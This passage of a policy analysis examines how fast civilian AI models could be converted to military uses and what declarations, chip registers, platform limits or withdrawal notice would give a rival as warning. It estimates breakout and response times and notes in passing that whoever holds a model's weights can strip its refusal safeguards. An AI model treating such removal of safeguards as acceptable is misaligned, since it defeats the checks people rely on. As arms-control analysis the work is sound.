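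Only two of the 32 entries are measured. The first, 90 days, is an upper limit based on the team that turned a newly released open model into a tested military one in under three months. The second, 195 days, is how long the Pentagon reportedly took to move about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude. Neither case is a perfect match, since neither team was secretly redirecting a civilian planning model.

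Three entries are calculated. The 13 days allow for 40 consecutive training runs, assumed to take eight hours each. The 415 days are the time needed to train a new frontier model on a tenth of OpenAI's chips, if retraining an existing model fails.

The estimate of zero warning for cyber operations assumes the model already has the skill. The British test of Mythos Preview supports this only in part, because the test network had no active defenders. Warning for weapons research starts at 13 days because a state would probably have to improve the model first. The reports produced with Mythos 5.2 fell well short of the feasibility threshold.

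The detection delays are guesses about how visible each activity is. The figure for cyber operations is low on the assumption that the rival has a source inside the unit. Field trials of a weapon might show up on satellite images, while a few scientists working with a model might escape notice for months. The response delays cover the time needed to patch networks, move forces or develop a defence against a new weapon.

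The next table combines these figures. It uses the low estimates for repurposing and fielding for a fast state, and the high estimates for a slow one. It does the same with the detection and response estimates for quick and slow rivals. The last four columns show usable warning in days.

| Redirection | Breakout time, fast or slow state | Fast state, quick rival | Fast state, slow rival | Slow state, quick rival | Slow state, slow rival |
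|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | 0 or 20 | −9 | −150 | 11 | −130 |
| Intelligence analysis and planning support | 8 or 285 | −9 | −142 | 268 | 135 |
| Weapons research | 13 or 429 | −31 | −347 | 385 | 69 |
| Control of weapons in the field | 120 or 1,095 | 76 | −240 | 1,051 | 735 |

A rival gets warning of a cyber redirection only if the rival is quick and the other state is slow, and the warning is then 11 days. Better intelligence would not help much against a fast state, because even if the rival learned of the decision on the day it was made, it would respond a week late.

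For planning and weapons research, whether the rival has any time to spare depends on how fast the state that declared the civilian use moves, not on how fast the rival responds. A fast state can have a headquarters using AI-made plans after 8 days, while the quickest rival needs 10 days to respond. If the state is slow, even a slow rival has 135 days to spare. Control of weapons leaves the most warning because it takes the longest, but a fast state could still finish eight months before a slow rival could respond.

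Gan's critical window of 6.9 months is about 207 days. A slow state leaves a window at least that long for planning, weapons research and weapons control, so monitoring it for those uses could be worthwhile. Monitoring would not be worthwhile for cyber operations, where the longest window is 13 days, or for weapons control by a fast state, where the window is 90 days.

The columns for slow states could overstate the warning. They add repurposing time to fielding time, but the two can overlap, since some engineers can install secure hardware while others retrain the model. They also include delays that a government could cut in a crisis. And a slow state can become a fast one as its army connects its data and trains its staff on other models, much as growing computing power shortens the window in Gan's pause. But a slow conversion involves more people and contracts, so the rival has a better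 chance of noticing it early. The weapons research figures also cover only the time to reach a design, so the rival has whatever further time it takes to build the weapon.

A cautious government would plan for a fast state and so, for three of the four redirections, would expect no usable warning from a declaration of civilian use, even with very good intelligence. This result depends heavily on the assumed response times. If a rival could respond to a new planning model in one day instead of 10, and found out on the first day, it would have 6 days of warning instead of none.

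### Can the rival simply do the same?

If models are easy to redirect, the rival can redirect its own, perhaps almost as quickly as the first state, so short warning may do little harm.

Suppose that two states need the same number of days, B, to redirect a model. One breaks its commitment, and its rival finds out D days later and starts to do the same. The cheating state is ready on day B and the rival on day D + B. Since the rival's response takes B days:

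usable warning = B − D − B = −D

The warning is negative however long B is, and the cheating state has the advantage to itself for D days. In the railway example, B was 42 days and D was 25. If both states cut B to 2 days, the head start would still be 25 days if the cheating stayed hidden that long. But if the cheating state attacked as soon as it was ready, the attack would reveal the change on day 2. The rival would be ready on day 4, so the head start would be only 2 days.

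Fast conversion can therefore shorten a head start when the rival can see the new use. Lack of warning would then matter only if the first hours or days decided the outcome.

Gan's results for equal rivals support this. When both countries have the same computing power and equally capable models, a country that cheats moves ahead at once, so the result depends on how large a lead it needs before the other can no longer recover. In Gan's example, no agreement works if a lead of six months' progress is enough. If the cheating country needs 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it needs 18, until month 22.8.

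Even in the main example, a follower that cheats from the start and gets no response overtakes the paused leader only temporarily. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. Gan therefore has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before the leader recovers.

#### Schelling's rearmament race

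Schelling looked at the same problem for nuclear weapons in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962). States that abolished the weapons would still know how to build them, so the threat of rebuilding might replace the threat of using them. He returned to the subject in "A world without nuclear weapons?" (2009) and doubted that such a world would be safer. On this account, the important facts about a disarmed country are how many weapons it could produce and how soon.

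In a serious crisis, every government would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild their weapons, and so would start building too. The first to finish might attack its rival's laboratories and stocks of material while making more weapons of its own. In Schelling's words, "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt." *Arms and Influence* argues similarly that, whether rearmament took days or months, the side that expected to finish first would expect to dominate.

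Equal ability to rearm does not protect a state if a rival that rearms first can stop it from finishing. Others were more hopeful that this equality would deter states from rearming. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) traces that idea to the American plan of 1946 to spread nuclear plants among countries. The writer Jonathan Schell revived it in 1984, arguing that "factory would deter factory" because a state that began to build bombs would know that others would soon have them too.

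The political scientist Kenneth Waltz objected that only finished weapons can deter. A state might also seize territory while its opponents were still rebuilding, then dare them to start a nuclear war to get it back. Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on such "virtual" arsenals, thought states in a race were very unlikely to plan to fire each weapon as soon as it was ready. Ford finds this unconvincing unless the slower side's means of rebuilding can survive an attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also disagrees with Schelling, arguing that the urge to strike first is far from irresistible.

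Nobody has seen a nuclear rearmament race of this kind, so the disagreement rests on judgements about how governments would behave when frightened. It does show that the hopeful argument holds only if the slower state can still respond and the faster one cannot take and keep anything in the meantime.

The number of weapons each side already has also matters. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) models two equal states that add weapons one unit at a time, where an attacker wins if it has at least a fixed multiple of the defender's weapons. Suppose that multiple is 1.5. If each state has two units, one secret addition gives a ratio of 3 to 2, which is just enough to win. If each has three, one secret addition gives only 4 to 3, which is not enough, so both states can safely stop at three.

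If a state could add four units before the other noticed, the same rule would require nine units each. A head start therefore threatens a well-armed rival less, but poor monitoring makes both sides arm more heavily to be safe. For AI, this suggests that a rival whose armed forces already use good models has less to fear if the other state converts one more civilian model to military use. It also suggests that unreliable declarations would encourage both states to put models into military use early.

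### Where a head start would matter

The reply that a rival can do the same is strongest for intelligence analysis and planning. Better forecasts and plans help an army gradually, and they don't prevent the other army from loading its own model. The cheating state could hide its advantage for months, but if it attacked, the rival could begin to catch up within days, provided its headquarters had the data links and trained staff. Waltz's land grab is the main exception. An army already massed at a border might need only one good plan to take what it wants, although the troops themselves would be a warning to its rival.

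The reply also holds for most weapons research, because design is an early step. If engineers need two years to build and test the weapon, a rival that learns of the design six months late still has 18 months to work on its own weapon or a defence. It would have much less time if the weapon needed little manufacturing.

When AI is used to control weapons, a rival's ability to respond in time depends on what each side has already built. A state that still has to make the vehicles gives its rival plenty of time. But if it already owns thousands of drones and only has to replace their software, a rival without a similar fleet cannot match it by redirecting a model. If both states have similar fleets, it is more plausible that the rival could respond this way, as long as a surprise attack could not destroy most of its drones on the ground.

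The reply is weakest for cyber operations. In a day, an attacker could copy secrets the rival can never get back, or install hidden access that lasts long after the rival has its own attack model. The rival could hit back with that model, but doing so would not repair its networks. The attacker could also target the data centres the rival needs to respond, a version of Schelling's attack on the laboratories.

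Cyberattacks are still unlikely to settle a rearmament race as completely as nuclear weapons might. A government can keep copies of a model's weights in many places, so an attacker would struggle to destroy them all. The rival can also use its own models to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. These repairs don't depend on warning, and they protect the rival even if the other state's declaration is false.

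All of this assumes that the rival has a comparable model and controls it. A state that relied on a foreign provider could lose access, as users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026, and would then have no model to redirect. The danger is greatest if the provider's government has broken its commitment.

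## Choosing what to disclose when conversion is fast

A negotiator who accepts these estimates has to assume that a declaration of civilian use will give no usable warning of a switch to cyber operations, planning or weapons research. The declaration may still be worth having if it is easy to obtain and nobody relies on it for warning. To get time to respond, the negotiator will have to ask for other things, most of which demand more of the declaring state.

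### What a declaration of use still offers

Even when conversion is fast, a declaration gives the rival a baseline for treating a change of use as a breach. This works only if the rival can find out who is using the model and the declaration is worded precisely, since "logistics" could mean moving tanks as well as coal. Russia and Belarus avoided the notification rules in 2022 by saying that their exercise was too small to count, and a state could just as easily say that its army uses the railway's AI planner only occasionally.

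A government that breaks a public commitment also damages its reputation. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects great powers that cannot shut down each other's AI to keep an agreement mainly to protect their reputations, and adds that a good reputation is more valuable while states still gain from trading with each other. If so, the commitment is weakest shortly before a war, when a government has mostly given up on that trade. The commitment also does nothing to prevent a breach that stays secret.

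A declaration is better evidence of present intent when the state gave up more to make it. A rival learns little from a bare statement, because a dishonest government can make one as easily as an honest one. The evidence is better if the state also lets foreign auditors watch the railway's system at work, because a government planning to convert the model would be less willing to admit them. Even then, a sincere government may change its mind within months.

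### Why more transparency can be dangerous

A state that discloses more than a statement of purpose faces what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat as the main obstacle to arms control. Its rival needs to see enough of its activity to be sure it is complying, but the same access can reveal its weaknesses. In their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed weaknesses in its forces. The naval treaties, which needed no inspectors, were more successful.

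Coe and Vaynman also build a model of the problem. One state can try to arm in secret, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps to a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × reward for complying ≥ (λ × gain from success) − cost of trying

The part in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light, because the model assumes that everyone can see a successful attempt. Suppose the reward is worth 5 points, success is worth 30 and each attempt subtracts 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the state expects to gain 2 points, and the other state needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting a failure to deter it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the expected gain is 5 points, and even certain detection is only just enough. Above 20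 per cent, no amount of monitoring deters the state.

Coe and Vaynman keep λ small by assuming that each round of their model is short, so the monitoring state can react before much has happened. If engineers can redirect an AI model between one check and the next, that assumption fails and λ is close to 1. The monitoring state can then check more often, which means asking for more access, or bargain over something that takes longer to convert.

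### Six alternatives

| Measure | Lead time it protects | What else the rival learns | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results on models | None directly | What the model can attack or detect | The state tests a different model, or improves it afterwards |
| Register of chips and data centres | Months, for training a new frontier model | How fast the state can mobilise computing power, and where it is | Most redirections need few chips and no new ones |
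| Notice of slow steps | Weeks or months of fielding time | Which commands are adopting AI, and when | The army finished the slow steps years ago |
| Limits on weapons platforms | Months or years, to build more | Numbers and bases, some already visible to satellites | Permitted vehicles get new software |
| Limits on general models, with exceptions for narrow ones | Months or more, for new general models | Training code and data | Existing general models stay in use |
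| Limits that guarantee a minimum time to danger | Two to three years, if the estimate is right | Almost everything above | Nobody knows how to measure the time |

#### Test results

Sharing test results on models that the public can already use exposes little, as Hickey notes, because anyone can run the tests. Results on unreleased and military models are harder to share. Hickey expects states to start by sharing with their allies, and thinks the United States and China would have to begin with less sensitive subjects.

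Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe three difficulties in testing a model: confirming that it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and measuring something that matters. Some chips can already run a test in a sealed environment that accepts only code both sides have approved. This would help with the first two difficulties, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand a determined state. It would not help with the third, because a new scaffold or a higher effort setting can change the result the next day.

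A bad score therefore guarantees the rival very little time to respond. A good score is more useful, because it gives the rival reason to start repairing its networks now instead of waiting for a sign of misuse. The rival may also take false comfort if it learns that its own models are better. Gan distinguishes keeping a lead in capability from keeping enough time to respond, and a state that has the lead may still lack the time it needs.

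#### Chips and data centres

The most detailed proposal for a register is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Each member would submit a list of its chips within 120 days, giving their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Members would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

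Inspectors could begin checking such a list immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if the state let them in. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips whose location could be verified by how quickly they responded to servers around the world, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the response.

The register would give a rival some warning of a new frontier model, which needs many chips for months, but almost no warning that civilian AI was being redirected to military use. The 18 GB300 chips that could run 1,000 planning agents equal about 45 H100s, so the register would include them, but only as one small cluster among thousands. The army might not even need its own cluster, because a civilian data centre could serve it over a cable without moving any chips or triggering the 14 days' notice.

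Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer text requests but cannot take part in a large training run. Under this restriction, the chips could still write a plan for moving a military division, because such a plan is also text.

Faster reporting would help with changes that the chips can register. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines secure processors that would monitor each AI chip. It argues that with nearly instant verification, a state that broke an agreement might have only hours to act decisively before its rival responded. A few hours may still be enough time for an attack on computer networks.

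#### Slow steps

A state could promise to give notice before it connects a general-purpose model to a classified network, an army's operational data or a weapon. Unlike writing a new prompt, these steps take long enough for advance notice to be useful. European states already announce large military exercises 42 days ahead.

American suppliers already publicise some of these steps, while outsiders have little evidence of them in China. Washington would therefore learn more than Beijing from a mutual promise, and Beijing might want something else in return.

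The promise would be hard to word. If it covered only an army's first connection, it would give no warning about the United States, which already had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks by May 2026. If it covered every new model, an army that followed Hegseth's 30-day rule might send a notice every few weeks, and the rival could soon stop paying attention, as Israel did with Egypt's exercises.

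#### Weapons platforms

Hickey would rather limit weapons platforms (the vehicles, missiles and launchers a model might control) than the models themselves. The example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched them being destroyed, but did not have to judge what any missile was for.

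Hickey concedes that inspectors could hardly confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could change the software after they left. A cap on the number of armed drones, whatever their software, would avoid this problem. The rival's lead time would then include the time to build more drones. But a cheap commercial drone can carry explosives, much as an airliner could carry bombs in 1932, so the cap would have to cover civilian drones or leave a large gap. It also would not cover cyber operations or planning.

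#### Narrow models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times that limit. Members would have to report runs above 10²² operations, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve them in writing at the site. Models that already exist could stay in use, but nobody could retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

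The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It has large gaps as a source of warning about military use. New prompts and scaffolds do not count as training. The Korean team that retrained a small model in military doctrine used about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, too few to require reporting. Doing the same to a model 100 times as large would take 6 × 10²², so the inspectors would have to approve it. They would therefore learn of extensive retraining of a frontier model for military use, but not of a conversion that needed only prompts, scaffolds or a little training.

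The exception for self-driving vehicles is also awkward, because driving across unfamiliar terrain is one of the civilian capabilities an army would most want to adapt.

Scher and colleagues discuss a related worry, that a state which kept its chips could break out before others stopped it. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft lets states keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on monitoring and enforcement to prevent a breakout.

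#### A minimum time to danger

In the 2015 Iran deal, negotiators decided that Iran should need a year to produce enough material for a nuclear bomb, and limited its centrifuges and uranium to match. Some advocates of a pause in AI development would similarly decide how long a skilled team with ample resources should need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, then limit models and chips accordingly. They suggest at least two to three years, and count AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons.

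Negotiators could achieve the same conversion time with different limits, for example by allowing a strong model and few chips or a weaker model and more chips. If somebody published a more efficient training method, negotiators would have to tighten the limits, even if that meant destroying the weights of models already in use.

Conversion time is very hard to estimate for AI. AI has no reliable counterpart to separative work, the measure of effort used in uranium enrichment. Each better model also helps researchers build the next one, so the last fifth of the progress needed may take less time than the fifth before it. A target of three years' warning leaves room for error. If the true time is a third of the estimate, a three-year target still gives one year of warning, while a one-year target gives only four months. However, nobody has shown that the error is at most threefold.

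One way to find out would be to give a team a permitted model and time how long it takes to make the model dangerous, but the agreement is meant to prevent that work. The team could stop early, but analysts would then have to extrapolate over the stretch where progress may speed up most. The measured time would also go out of date as computing power grew, like the follower's catch-up time in Gan's pause.

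The approach is even less suited to fast redirections. If the freight model can already plan troop movements, limiting future models will not restore the lost warning time. The negotiator could try to limit fielding instead. If both armies kept general models off their operational networks, a planning redirection would take closer to the 285 days estimated for a slow state than to the 8 days for a fast one. But the American forces, at least, would have to give up systems they used in a war in 2026, and they seem unlikely to agree.

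### Which measures expose most

Tests of military models probably suffer most from the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because the result is what the state needs to keep secret. A state that proved its model could not find submarines would also show its rival where to hide missiles. Detailed records from data centres come next. According to Daley, monitors checking a single training run might learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. Even regular summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments.

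As a partial remedy, Daley proposes monitoring that reports compliance findings separately from all other information and lets the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley admits that whether this would work against a hostile government is still conjecture.

A register of chips creates a more basic problem, because a rival could also use it as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at declared sites, where they are easier to monitor and disable, and their draft permits military attacks on data centres as a last resort against a forbidden project. This vulnerability may strengthen enforcement, but Coe and Vaynman expect an inspected state to fear it.

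Accepting limits on weapons platforms reveals less when satellites can already count them. How much a state reveals by giving notice of the slow steps in conversion depends on how specific the notice is. A general announcement that the army will connect a model to its supply records gives away little, but one that names the headquarters and the date might help an attacker.

### Withdrawal notice as lead time

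Most arms control treaties let members leave after a period of notice, which gives a rival legally required lead time. There is no detection delay, because the departing state announces the change itself. The notice reveals almost nothing except the intention to leave.

| Treaty or proposal | Notice before withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year |
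| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 6 months |
| Scher and colleagues' draft (2025) | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal (2026) | 4 months |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.

The two AI proposals differ because they protect different states. Finke worries about a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so Finke thinks members should be free to respond within that time. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. Without such an outsider, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

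To protect the countries that remain in the agreement, Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to send its large chip clusters abroad or destroy them under supervision during the 12 months before it leaves. The state would then still be years from breakout when it left. They recognise that this would be hard to enforce, and it is difficult to imagine either Washington or Beijing complying.

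A state can also use the notice period to prepare. The United States gave notice under the INF Treaty in February 2019 and left on 2 August. On 18 August it tested a missile of a kind the treaty had banned, having begun research that the treaty allowed in 2017. If preparation is legal during the notice, the rival's warning is:

usable warning = the longer of notice and breakout time − response delay

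Under the earlier estimates for a fast state and a slow rival, three months' notice gives the rival 30 days to spare for cyber operations and for planning, where it needs 60 days to respond. The rival is still 90 days late for weapons research and 60 days late for control of weapons. Six months' notice reduces both delays to about zero.

These results assume that the state gives notice and does so honestly. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it that June, one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. The United Nations has not recognised the withdrawal. Negotiators can rule out such a claim by adding a sentence that says a suspended notice period starts again from the beginning, but a state planning a surprise attack would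 not give notice.

### A specimen declaration

As an early step towards the treaty they propose, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China exchange confidential reports each year on their most important AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres. A rival would learn a good deal from these reports, but would gain hardly any time to respond if a civilian system were converted to military use.

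The sample declaration below is for the model that plans railway freight. It includes additional fields that might give a rival state warning of conversion to military use. The deadlines for answering questions come from the draft treaty. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them.

| Field | Specimen entry | Time it gives a rival |
|---|---|---|
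| Purpose | Planning freight trains, including army freight booked on ordinary commercial terms | None, but it sets the baseline |
| Operator | The national railway's planning office | None |
| Model | Name, version and fingerprint of the weights | None, because prompts and scaffolds can change |
| Safeguards | The model refuses to plan attacks | None, because whoever holds the weights can remove them |
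| Computing power | 40 chips at one named data centre | None |
| Test results | Scores on public tests of planning and hacking | None, though a high score is a reason to prepare now |
| Army's own models | Whether any general model already has access to the army's operational data | None directly, but it shows whether fielding is likely to take days or months |
| Connections | Timetables, stock records and maps, with 90 days' notice of any link to a military network | Up to 90 days |
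| Change of use | 90 days' notice before the model, a copy or a retrained version serves a military user | Up to 90 days |
| Questions | Acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within 5 days | A few days or weeks, if it settles an ambiguous report sooner |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice, which starts again after any suspension | Up to 90 days |

Two of the entries need careful wording. A declaration of purely civilian use would be false from the first day, because railways carry army freight in peacetime, and the rival would not know which military trains to worry about. The change-of-use entry has to cover copies of the AI, because the original could go on planning coal deliveries while a copy worked for the army.

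Washington and Beijing now have a forum where they could exchange such a document. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent announced the start of their AI dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would suit urgent questions better than an annual meeting.

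If the state honours the 90-day notice, a slow rival has 30 days to spare before a headquarters is using the model's plans. If the state ignores it and moves fast, the slow rival is 142 days late, as it would have been without the notice, though it can point to a clear breach. A government that expected war would be reluctant to wait 90 days before using its best planner, and might offer 30. A quick rival would then still have 20 days to spare, but a slow one would be 30 days late.

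The declaring state will probably resist the entry on the army's own models most, because it describes the army rather than the railway. The negotiator could offer to drop the chip count and the test scores in exchange for it. The entry could be a simple yes or no, without naming any headquarters. The rival would then know whether to prepare for a conversion that takes about a week or one that could take most of a year.
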